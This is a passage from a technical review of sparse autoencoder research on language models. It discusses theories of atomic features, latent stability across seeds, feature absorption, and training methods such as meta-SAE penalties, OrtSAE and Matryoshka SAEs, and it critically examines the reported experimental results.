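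Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that one of the SAE's directions is close to the atom's and that the latent fires on nearly the same inputs. The theorem assumes that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible and that its k equals K. It also assumes that no atom always accompanies another and that strengths vary smoothly.

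The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of m. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered many more than the guarantee covers.

The principle also explains how atoms could exist even though different seeds produce different latents. Two runs should both learn the common atoms but may learn different rare ones, because neither has enough latents for all of them. This fits the finding that unstable latents fire less often, though Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared latents that fire more often than shared ones.

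### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 from Google and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B from Nvidia. These embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, which has 3,072 dimensions in the Google model and 4,096 in the Nvidia model. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million of these vectors, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as width increased.

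The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues call such latents persistent. They count two latents as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use the same threshold, but they don't apply it to decoder directions alone. Peng and colleagues also trained a second Gemini SAE with a different seed at three of the widths.

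| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The headline figure of about 70% is for SAEs with 4,096 latents. With 32,768 latents, the percentage is lower but the number of persistent latents is much higher (15,881 for Gemini, compared with 2,974), as the recovery principle predicts. Persistent latents also tended to fire more often. The last column shows that almost half the latents in the 32,768-latent SAE had no match in the second run, which confirms the seed problem.

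A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, which is about 0.09 for the best match among 131,072 random directions in this space. But, as with stitching, simple combinations also pass this threshold, so a "red triangle" latent would count as persistent if the larger SAEs had only "red". Comparing activations is stricter, because the activations of these two latents have a correlation of only 0.5 in the coloured-shapes data. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations, 59.7% of the 4,096 latents on Gemini and 66.4% on Nemotron were still persistent. Still, a common enough combination might get its own latent at every width, so persistence is evidence for atoms but does not prove that a particular latent is one.

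The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different collections of text share the atoms that are common in both collections. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two SAEs for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. They compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually about 1%. This baseline is easy to beat because each principal component depends on all the earlier ones, so a small change in the data can alter many of them.

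As a more demanding control for the related question of seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed. Agreement between runs therefore depends on something the model has learned, unlike the interpretability scores discussed earlier.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the theory, also predicted that SAEs on different embedding models share features. The evidence for this is more modest. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents on Gemini (8%) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher with those of at least one Nemotron latent.

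#### Parents that disappear and return

A third theorem extends the recovery principle to hierarchies of parent and child features, and implies that a large enough SAE has a latent for each. Feature splitting seems to conflict with this, but Peng and colleagues' third prediction is that a general latent lost to splitting should come back in a still larger SAE.

They tested this with word prefixes, cities (by country and continent) and species (from kingdom to genus). For each category, they chose the single latent and threshold that worked best on half the data and calculated the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

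The whole cycle occurs on Gemini for words that start with "a". For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words on which the SAE's best "a" latent fired.

| Latents | Active latents allowed | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents had replaced the general "a" latent for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each one's direction contained some of the "a" direction. The largest SAE had the general latent again, alongside the specific ones.

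But the largest SAE also had four times as many active latents. When the researchers allowed 128 active latents at every width, the dip disappeared. The general latent was probably missing because the limit on active latents kept the SAE from activating it along with the specific one, so width alone doesn't explain its return. This also helps reconcile the theory with the proof that an L1 penalty rewards absorption. The theory assumes a fixed limit of K active latents, and an SAE that stays within the limit gains nothing by using fewer.

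However, a smaller share of latents is stable when more are allowed to be active. In the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE, the persistent share fell from 72.6% to 58.7% when the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8% as the number went from 32 to 80. The theory depends on the right K, which nobody knows for a real model. A later section returns to that choice.

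### When parent and child directions mix

Even under the theory, the directions for a parent and child are not unique. Let z_i and a_i be the parent's strength and direction, and z_j and a_j the child's. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any λ ≥ 0,

z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + λz_j) a_i + z_j (a_j − λa_i).

Multiplying out the right-hand side adds and subtracts λz_j a_i, so the total doesn't change. The child's latent changes direction but not strength, and the parent's latent keeps its direction but fires more strongly when the child is present. Since the child never occurs without the parent, both latents fire on the same inputs as before.

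With λ above zero, the child's direction contains a negative amount of the parent's. The equation also holds for negative λ, which adds some of the parent to the child, but the parent's latent then fires more weakly and may stop altogether. For the word "elephant", with both features at strength 1 and perpendicular directions, the options look like this:

| λ | Strength of "starts with E" | Direction of the "elephant" latent | Cosine between the two latents' directions |
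|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | elephant − 0.5 · E | −0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | elephant | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | elephant + 0.5 · E | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0 | elephant + E | 0.71 |

The last row is full absorption. In the other three rows, both latents fire whenever they should, but decoder tests would treat the three rows differently. The nearest-neighbour test would count the third row as a pair of similar directions, and a meta-SAE might split that row's "elephant" latent in two. For parents and children, the third theorem guarantees only that the latents fire on the right inputs, so only a test of when the latents fire can resolve such cases.

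The same freedom could explain some of the disagreement between seeds. If one run ends at λ = 0.5 and another at λ = −0.5, the cosine between their "elephant" directions is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.7 they would count as different latents, although they fire on the same inputs. TopK training does not favour either value, since both give the same reconstruction with the same number of active latents. An L1 penalty favours negative λ, which may be one reason why SAEs trained with it are more consistent across seeds, although the solution they share has more absorption.

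### Features with more than one dimension

All of this assumes that a feature is a single direction with a strength. Some researchers argue that certain features need several dimensions. The standard example is the months, whose latents form a circle in SAEs on GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with December next to January. On this view, the model represents the time of year as a position on a curve, called a feature manifold, and the twelve months are only points along it.

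A circle has no natural set of atoms. An SAE can cover it with eight latents that each fire on one stretch, or with 24 that fire on shorter ones. Rotating all the directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so different seeds could easily produce different latents.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how this would affect large SAEs. When they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen. An SAE might therefore use new latents to divide up a common manifold instead of representing rarer features, which would undermine the recovery principle.

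In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If every feature is a manifold and β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so it becomes a smaller share of N as N grows. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was a manifold. If all features are single directions, N latents find the N most common features, which agrees with Peng and colleagues.

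Michaud and colleagues don't know which case applies to real models. When the points on their manifolds also varied in distance from the centre, the loss soon levelled off and the SAEs stopped dividing up the manifolds. Decoder directions offer a partial check, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.97 if 24 latents divide a circle evenly and 0.71 if eight do. The average nearest-neighbour cosines reported earlier for ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were between 0.33 and 0.55, so most latents there are probably not packed tightly onto low-dimensional manifolds. A minority could be, and the averages would not reveal manifolds divided among only a few latents.

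The unstable latents on GPT-2 give some support to the multi-dimensional view. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same subspace in every run. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents' directions effectively span about 60% of the available dimensions, much more than one plane. These latents could belong to many small manifolds, but the researchers don't claim this explains every unstable latent.

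Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce manifolds too. They took 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini SAE and recorded their activations on all 366 dates of the year. They ignored the decoder directions, so any shape had to come from which latents fired together and how strongly. The dates still formed a closed loop. The activations of eight colour latents likewise arranged 374 colours by hue.

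This shows that circles are compatible with atoms, but it doesn't settle which of the two views is right, because an SAE that had divided a circle into 12 stretches would give the same result. Repeating the analysis with other seeds would be more informative, because if the eight colours are atoms, the same eight should reappear in each run, whereas latents that merely divide up a continuous range of hues could fall in different places. The experiments would also need to cover more than embedding models, as Peng and colleagues suggest, since most of the SAEs discussed here take a language model's internal activations as input, one token at a time.

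The easiest precaution when testing a dictionary is to train a second SAE with a different seed and report results separately for latents that appear in both runs. A latent that appears in only one run may still be useful, but its high score on an atomicity test is weak evidence that the model itself uses that unit.

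## Training against a meta-SAE

Levinson's *MetaSAEs*, published in April 2026, turns the meta-SAE test into a training method. The method trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizes the main SAE when its decoder directions are easy to decompose. On GPT-2 large, this slightly improved two measures of atomicity but worsened reconstruction. On one of these measures, however, ordinary SAEs in the same experiment differ from each other by nearly as much as the reported improvement, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed.

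### Where the idea came from

In a comment on the forum post about feature absorption, Bussmann, one of the researchers who introduced meta-SAEs, suggested training an SAE and a meta-SAE as opponents. The setup would resemble a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fake data and a second learns to detect it. The SAE would have to find directions that the meta-SAE could not easily decompose. Bussmann hoped that this would remove the "starts with L" part from the direction of a "lion" latent, so that the general "starts with L" latent would fire on "lion" again. Bussmann also predicted that sparsity or reconstruction would get worse.

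One of the absorption researchers replied that this was the wrong approach because it pushed even harder for a single sparse decomposition, which the model might not have. They preferred to combine several decompositions at different levels of detail. Bussmann thought both directions were worth pursuing, and later worked on Matryoshka SAEs, which follow the second. Levinson cites the post that introduced meta-SAEs but not this comment, and so may have had the idea independently.

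### The penalty and the training loop

Levinson calls the main SAE the primary SAE. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of its latent i, and d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of that direction, the decomposability penalty is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The penalty is 1 when the meta-SAE reproduces the direction exactly, and it falls as the squared error grows. The constant σ² sets how quickly it falls. The primary SAE minimises

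L = L_SAE + λ₂P,

where L_SAE is the ordinary BatchTopK loss, P is the penalty for the dictionary as a whole and λ₂ is its weight. The two SAEs take turns:

1. The primary SAE trains for ten steps on the language model's activations, using the combined loss. The meta-SAE stays frozen and acts only as a critic.
2. The meta-SAE trains for five steps on the primary SAE's current decoder directions, using its own reconstruction loss.
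3. The cycle repeats until training ends.

The meta-SAE has to be frozen because the two SAEs have opposite objectives. If the combined loss could also update the meta-SAE, the easiest way to reduce the penalty would be to make its reconstructions worse.

In the earlier "elephant" example, the "elephant" latent has the direction (elephant + E)/√2 after full absorption, where E stands for "starts with E". Many other words share E, so the meta-SAE probably has a meta-latent for it. That meta-latent accounts for half of the direction's squared length, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. With σ² = 1, the penalty is 0.61. If the latent's direction changes to "elephant" alone and the meta-SAE can't reconstruct any of it, the penalty falls to 0.37.

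But the primary SAE then also has to fire "starts with E", or its reconstruction of the word will lack that feature. Under BatchTopK, this extra activation leaves one fewer for another token, which is the drawback the forum comment predicted. The penalty acts only on decoder directions, so it doesn't directly make the general latent fire. Whether the latent fires depends on whether using the activation there reduces the overall reconstruction error.

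As with an L1 penalty, the primary SAE can reduce this penalty by rescaling. If it doubles the length of every direction and halves every activation, its reconstructions and the ranking that BatchTopK uses stay the same. But the meta-SAE's squared errors become four times as large if its reconstructions grow in proportion. An error of 0.5 becomes 2, and the penalty drops from 0.61 to 0.14. Anyone who reimplements the method should therefore scale the directions to length one before calculating the penalty. Levinson's code is public, so this step is easy to compare with the original.

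The extra computation is moderate. Passing 20,480 directions through a meta-SAE with 1,800 meta-latents takes about as many multiplications as passing 1,800 additional tokens through the primary SAE.

### Where the penalty pushes hardest

The size of the penalty is a poor guide to how strongly it changes a latent, because training follows the slope of the loss. Let r = d − d̂ be the part of a direction that the meta-SAE misses, and ε = ‖r‖² the squared error. If the meta-SAE finds the best reconstruction its active meta-latents allow, the gradient of the penalty is

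∇p = −(2r/σ²) exp(−ε/σ²).

Training moves against the gradient, so the direction moves along r, away from the parts that the meta-SAE already has. The strength of this push is

‖∇p‖ = (2√ε/σ²) exp(−ε/σ²).

Setting the derivative of the push's logarithm with respect to ε to zero gives 1/(2ε) = 1/σ², so the push is strongest when the squared error ε is σ²/2.

Part of this push only makes the direction longer, which has no effect if its length is fixed at one. The part that rotates the direction is smaller by a factor of √(1 − ε), which moves the maximum to

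ε = (1 + σ² − √(1 + σ⁴)) / 2.

This is close to σ²/2 when σ² is small, but at σ² = 1 it is 0.29 instead of 0.5. The table gives the strength of the rotating push for three values of σ². Levinson chose σ² = 1, and the other two values are for illustration.

| Squared error of the meta-SAE | σ² = 0.25 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
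| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A small σ² concentrates the push on directions the meta-SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. With σ² = 1, the push is substantial for errors between 0.1 and 0.7. The meta-SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small explained 55% of the variance, an average error of roughly 0.45. If Levinson's meta-SAE has similar errors, σ² = 1 pushes on most of the dictionary, which may be why that value worked better than the others.

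A large σ² spreads the push more evenly but also weakens it. The penalty is then approximately 1 − ε/σ², so only the ratio λ₂/σ² matters. Changing σ² with λ₂ fixed therefore changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape, which makes the results of a grid search over the two harder to interpret.

It follows from the first row of the table that the penalty does not push on a direction the meta-SAE reproduces exactly. The penalty is at its maximum there, so its slope is zero. A perfectly composed "red triangle" latent would stay where it was until other parts of the loss, or an imperfect meta-SAE, moved it away from that maximum.

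The penalty also affects latents that share nothing with others. With 1,800 meta-latents for 20,480 directions, the meta-SAE can copy about 9% of the dictionary. By the chance formula given earlier, eight random meta-latents in 1,280 dimensions would explain about 9% of each remaining direction. Random directions would therefore have an average penalty of about 0.46 at σ² = 1. If the meta-SAE happens to copy an atomic latent closely, the penalty pushes it like any other, although that latent has nothing to separate. Levinson did not test other sizes of meta-SAE, and a larger one would make more such copies.

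### The experiment on GPT-2 large

Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The runs used 100 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used for their BatchTopK SAEs. The baseline SAE had no meta-SAE. The others had one with 1,800 meta-latents and covered a grid of values for λ₂ and σ².

The grid included runs with λ₂ = 0, in which a meta-SAE trained but did not affect the primary SAE. Levinson recommends λ₂ between 0.1 and 0.3 with σ² of about 1, and suggests the lower end of the λ₂ range where reconstruction matters most. Levinson selected the configuration with λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1.

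| Measure | Baseline SAE | With penalty (λ₂ = 0.3, σ² = 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean \|φ\| (average correlation between latents' firing) | 2.27 × 10⁻³ | about 2.10 × 10⁻³ | −7.5% |
| Mean fuzzing score | 0.230 | 0.248 | +7.6% |
| Squared error | 0.097 | about 0.106 | +9.3% |
| CE increase, as a share of the model's own CE | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 points |
| Latents that never fire | 2 | 0 | −2 |

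Both measures of atomicity improved, and both measures of reconstruction got worse. The SAE trained against a meta-SAE damaged the language model's predictions about a quarter more than the baseline SAE did. Levinson calls the loss in reconstruction quality modest, based partly on a comparison of the squared error with the typical length of an activation vector. A later section examines that comparison.

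#### The drop in co-occurrence

The 7.5% figure comes from comparing the selected SAE with a single baseline SAE, whose mean |φ| was unusually high. Four other ordinary SAEs in the experiment averaged 2.15 × 10⁻³. The selected SAE is only 0.05 × 10⁻³ (about 2%) below that average, while the baseline is 0.12 × 10⁻³ above it.

The sample of text is unlikely to explain these differences. As calculated earlier, sampling noise contributes only about 0.13 × 10⁻³ to each pair's |φ|, and averaging over 209 million pairs makes the total very stable. The differences must come mostly from training, so training several SAEs with different seeds at λ₂ = 0.3, and as many at λ₂ = 0, would resolve them, but using more text would not.

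Choosing the best of several settings adds to the problem. When results vary by chance from run to run, the chosen setting will usually look better than it would in a new run. Using the new run's results would remove this bias.

Levinson argues that the penalty must cause the reduction in mean |φ|, because the runs with λ₂ = 0 show no systematic reduction and the effect grows steadily with λ₂. But the strongest penalty in the grid raised mean |φ|, so the effect doesn't grow steadily and that part of the argument fails. The penalty may still have a real effect at moderate strengths, since a very strong one could distort the dictionary enough to create new correlations.

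Even a reliable drop would have two possible explanations. Levinson reports that the penalty mainly moved positive correlations towards zero and left the many weakly negative ones much as they were. We would expect this if latents stopped sharing parts, but absorption also removes positive correlations, as the earlier parent-and-child example showed. A first-letter test for absorption, which was the subject of the forum suggestion, could distinguish these explanations if run on both SAEs.

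#### The rise in fuzzing scores

Levinson paired the latents of the two SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions and found an acceptable partner for 20,456 of the 20,480. The latent from the SAE with the penalty had the higher fuzzing score in 51.6% of pairs. The difference in average scores is statistically significant (p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁶).

The p-value is so small because there are so many latents, but the effect itself is slight. On Levinson's scale, where guessing scores 0, a rise from 0.230 to 0.248 means the judge went from picking the real example 61.5% of the time to 62.4%. The relative improvement is 7.6% on that scale but only 1.5% in accuracy, because the two measures have different zero points.

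The p-value also doesn't account for differences between training runs. It is convincing evidence that these two SAEs have different average scores under this scoring procedure, but it can't establish that the penalty caused the difference, since two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds could also differ significantly when a test compares 20,000 latents. The scores of the four other ordinary SAEs would show how large such differences usually are.

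### Levinson's answers to other explanations

Levinson considers several ways the results could be misleading and answers some of them well. Latents that rarely fire would lower mean |φ| without being more atomic, but the selected SAE has no dead latents, and its firing rates are distributed much like the baseline's. Better reconstruction might also have made latents easier to explain, but reconstruction got worse.

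The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is specialisation, since a latent can score higher on fuzzing just by being narrower. Levinson argues that real splitting can be recognised, because if the penalty separates a blended latent into its meanings, the old latent should correlate strongly with several new latents that have clearly different meanings. Levinson looked for such cases and describes four in detail, two from GPT-2 large and two from Gemma 2 9B.

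Two of the cases are the "too" and "cookies" latents discussed earlier, whose meanings the baseline SAEs blend and the SAEs with the penalty separate. In the third, a GPT-2 latent for "let" splits into latents for suggestions ("let's go"), transitions ("let me now turn to") and permission. In the fourth, a Gemma latent for "flash" splits into latents for sudden events and Adobe Flash.

| Word, with the old latent's fuzzing score | New latent | Fuzzing score | φ with the old latent | φ² |
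|---|---|---|---|---|
| too (0.727) | excess | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.50 |
| | "also" | 0.174 | 0.799 | 0.64 |
| let (0.641) | suggestion | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.48 |
| | transition | 0.273 | 0.486 | 0.24 |
| | permission | 0.497 | 0.435 | 0.19 |
| cookies (0.493) | food | 0.548 | 0.741 | 0.55 |
| | web tracking, first latent | 0.345 | 0.875 | 0.77 |
| | web tracking, second latent | 0.541 | 0.621 | 0.39 |
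| flash (0.602) | sudden event | 0.363 | 0.857 | 0.73 |
| | Adobe Flash | 0.725 | 0.173 | 0.03 |

These examples are the most direct evidence that the method can separate meanings, and the descriptions of the new latents are plausible. But the examples fit poorly with the rise in fuzzing score across the whole dictionary. In all four cases, the new latents score lower on average than the old one, and for "too" each of them scores lower. If visible splits tend to lower the score, the overall rise must have another cause, which may be specialisation. The new latent for excess also suggests specialisation, because its explanation adds a restriction to "regret, limitation, or negative outcome" that the old one didn't have.

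#### How clean the splits are

The correlations also allow a check on whether the new latents really fire on different tokens. For latents that fire rarely, φ is close to N₁₁/√(N_old N_new), where N₁₁ counts the tokens on which both fire and the other two numbers count each latent's own firings. N₁₁ can't be larger than N_new, so

φ² ≤ N₁₁ / N_old.

The last column of the table is therefore the smallest share of the old latent's firings that the new latent can cover. If the new latents never fire together, these shares add up to at most about 1.

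For "let", the new latents' shares of the old latent's tokens add up to 0.90, which is compatible with a clean split into three. For "too", they add up to 1.14, so both new latents must fire on at least 14% of the old latent's tokens. For "cookies", the shares for the food latent and the first web latent add up to 1.31 (before rounding), so both fire on at least 31% of the old latent's tokens, although Levinson calls this a clean two-way split.

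The two latents may fire together because the context is ambiguous. A language model reads from left to right, and the text before the word "cookies" may not show which kind is meant. The model could then represent both meanings, and an accurate SAE would activate both latents. Checking the passages where both fire would show whether the context was ambiguous.

In the "Flash" example, the Adobe Flash latent has a φ of only 0.173 with the old latent, which Levinson attributes to the rarity of this meaning. That explanation is right if the old latent fires on nearly all the tokens where the new one does. But φ could be just as low if the new latent fires mostly on tokens where the old one doesn't, in which case the baseline SAE may already have represented Adobe Flash with some other latent. Counting the tokens on which both latents fire would show which is the case.

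All four cases also need a comparison with ordinary seed differences. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents, so one will sometimes separate meanings that the other blends. Running the same search between two ordinary SAEs would show how often this happens without a penalty. It would also help to search for latents in the penalised SAE that the baseline splits. If the penalty works as Levinson describes, these should be much rarer than baseline latents that the penalised SAE splits.

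### The run on Gemma 2 9B

Levinson also tried the method on Gemma 2 9B, a newer and much larger model than GPT-2 large. The same setting worked best (λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1), raising the mean fuzzing score by 8.6%. Levinson stopped training before the SAEs had converged and describes the result as directional, meaning that it suggests the effect's direction but not its size.

The unmodified Gemma model, with no SAE involved, had a cross-entropy of 7.12 nats per token in this run, which suggests a technical fault. This is equivalent to a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) of about 1,240, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,240 equally likely tokens. By comparison, *CDQuant* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, measured a perplexity of 10.7, or 2.37 nats, for the uncompressed Gemma 2 9B on ordinary web text. A different choice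 of text could explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of more than 100.

Perplexity can depend heavily on how researchers divide up the text. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured a perplexity of 459 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B on separate 256-token blocks, and 46 with a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens. Duan warns that separate blocks can inflate perplexity because the model loses its context at the start of each one. The two measurements also used different software, so context may not explain the whole difference. Another possible cause in Levinson's case is a missing start-of-text token, which Gemma models expect at the start of every input.

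If the fault affects only the cross-entropy calculation, the fuzzing scores are still valid, but the reported damage to the model's predictions is not. As a percentage of 7.12 nats, a CE increase looks only a third as large as it would on a baseline of 2.37. If the fault also affected the activations used for training, both SAEs learned to describe a model that was not working normally. The comparison between them would still be fair, but it might not apply to Gemma in ordinary use. The sensible latents for cookies and Adobe Flash suggest that the activations carried at least some normal information. Measuring the unmodified model's perplexity on the same inputs before training any SAE would catch such a fault with almost no extra work.

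## Training with orthogonality, nested dictionaries or consistency

Levinson's decomposability penalty requires a second SAE in the training loop, but four other methods with similar aims do not. OrtSAE pushes similar decoder directions apart. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside the full one and train each to reconstruct the input on its own. C²R discourages spreading one concept over several latents, and Tree SAE builds parent and child latents into the architecture. In most direct comparisons, Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption but lose some reconstruction quality. OrtSAE and C²R reduce absorption less but reconstruct almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

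### OrtSAE

The direction of a "red square" latent is close to that of "red", and after absorption the direction of the "elephant" latent is close to that of "starts with E". Korznikov and colleagues designed OrtSAE to penalise such similarities directly. It adds a term to the BatchTopK loss:

L = L_SAE + γ · (1/m) Σᵢ (max_{j≠i} cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))²

The term sums, over the m latents, the squared cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar other decoder direction. Its weight γ is 0.25. A fully absorbed "elephant" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with "starts with E" and contributes 0.5 to the sum, while a latent whose closest neighbour has a cosine of 0.1 contributes 0.01.

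Comparing all 65,536 latents with each other would take about 4.3 billion cosine calculations at every step. OrtSAE instead shuffles the latents into eight random chunks of 8,192 and compares only latents in the same chunk, which takes an eighth as many. With a fixed chunk size, the number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of latents, not its square. Any two latents share a chunk in about one step out of eight, so over roughly 244,000 training steps the penalty could push any similar pair apart about 30,000 times.

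Calculating the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well and made training 11% slower than with BatchTopK. Using 64 chunks reduced the slowdown to 4%. But smaller chunks miss more similar pairs, and the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64.

#### What improved

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption, 15% less composition, 9% more distinct latents and 6% better removal of spurious correlations than with BatchTopK. The average nearest-neighbour cosine, which the penalty targets directly, was 2.7 times lower.

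The drop in absorption is the best evidence, because absorption is about when latents fire, while the penalty acts only on decoder directions. The drop was 57% at layer 20 of the same model and 53% on Llama 3 8B. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a drop of 57% after training its own OrtSAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 100. It is therefore safer to expect a reduction of just over half than one of 65%.

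About 9% of OrtSAE's latents are distinct, meaning that they have a cosine below 0.2 with every latent in the BatchTopK SAE. By the same measure, 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents are distinct from OrtSAE's. A latent can count as distinct without representing anything, since even a random direction's closest match would have a cosine of only about 0.10. Jin and colleagues found that 4.6% of the latents in their OrtSAE never fired, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. If the original OrtSAE had a similar share of dead latents, they could make up as much as half of the 9%.

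Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether researchers can remove one concept without damaging another. They train a classifier on biased data in which, for example, profession always coincides with gender. They then zero the latents most closely tied to gender and measure how well the classifier recognises professions. At layer 20, OrtSAE raised the score from 0.308 to 0.322 on Gemma and from 0.103 to 0.151 on Llama. It scored about the same as BatchTopK on automated interpretability and on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing others.

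Korznikov and colleagues also looked for BatchTopK latents that are sums of OrtSAE latents. A latent that fires only on "Queen" splits into one for that word and one for royal titles. A "jaw" latent splits into one for "jaw", one for mouths and one for the token "aw". They selected latents that OrtSAE's directions could reconstruct with a cosine above 0.95, so the examples don't show how often latents split this cleanly.

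Reconstruction worsened slightly. At layer 20, explained variance fell from 0.843 to 0.836 on Gemma and from 0.769 to 0.762 on Llama. At layer 12, the increase in cross-entropy (CE) loss grew from 0.0779 to 0.0786 nats per token.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train one list of latents but calculate several reconstructions from it, each using only the first m latents:

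L = Σ_{m ∈ M} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

In the main experiment, the sizes in M were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they have to cover general concepts. The last 34,816 contribute only to the reconstruction that uses the full dictionary, so they can specialise.

The "elephant" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that "starts with E" is in the small dictionary, that "elephant" is only in the full one, and that both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. On the word "elephant", the two codes then compare as follows:

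| Code | Error with the small dictionary | Error with the full dictionary | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE trains only on the full dictionary's error, which is the same for both codes, so training favors the one with fewer active latents. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the loss for every dictionary that contains the parent but not the child. With five dictionary sizes, it can add up to 4.

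Nested dictionaries protect against absorption only if a size boundary separates the parent latent from the child. More than half of the latents are in the last group, and the loss does nothing to prevent absorption between two latents in that group. Choosing new random sizes for each batch avoids fixed boundaries, but on Gemma this performed about the same or slightly worse.

#### From simulated data to Gemma

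Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on simulated data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could be active only when its parent was. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents showed the usual absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing, and it recovered the true directions almost exactly.

The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words no longer fired on the two names, because each now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had the specific latents as well as a general one that still fired on both names.

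On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the differences were large:

| Measure at L0 = 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests closer to practical use. In sparse probing, a classifier recognises a concept, such as a text's sentiment or language, from a single latent. Across 35 such tasks, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0. They also clearly beat all six other types of SAE on SCR and on targeted probe perturbation (TPP). TPP tests whether setting the latents for one class to zero worsens only the classifier for that class. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of the Matryoshka SAEs' scores held steady or improved, while those of other SAEs often fell.

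They showed no clear advantage on a model trained to play chess, where researchers know many of the features to look for, and did slightly worse there at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the model's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions.

The effect on the language model's predictions depends on L0. Korznikov and colleagues measured a CE increase 15% larger than for BatchTopK at an L0 of 40, but only about 1% larger at 70. Training took about 50% longer in the original experiments and 15% longer in those of Korznikov and colleagues. Users can give up some of the benefit to get better reconstruction. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each reconstruction in proportion to the number of latents it added, the CE increase was similar to BatchTopK's, but absorption and SCR got worse. Using three sizes instead of five had a similar effect.

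#### Balancing absorption against hedging

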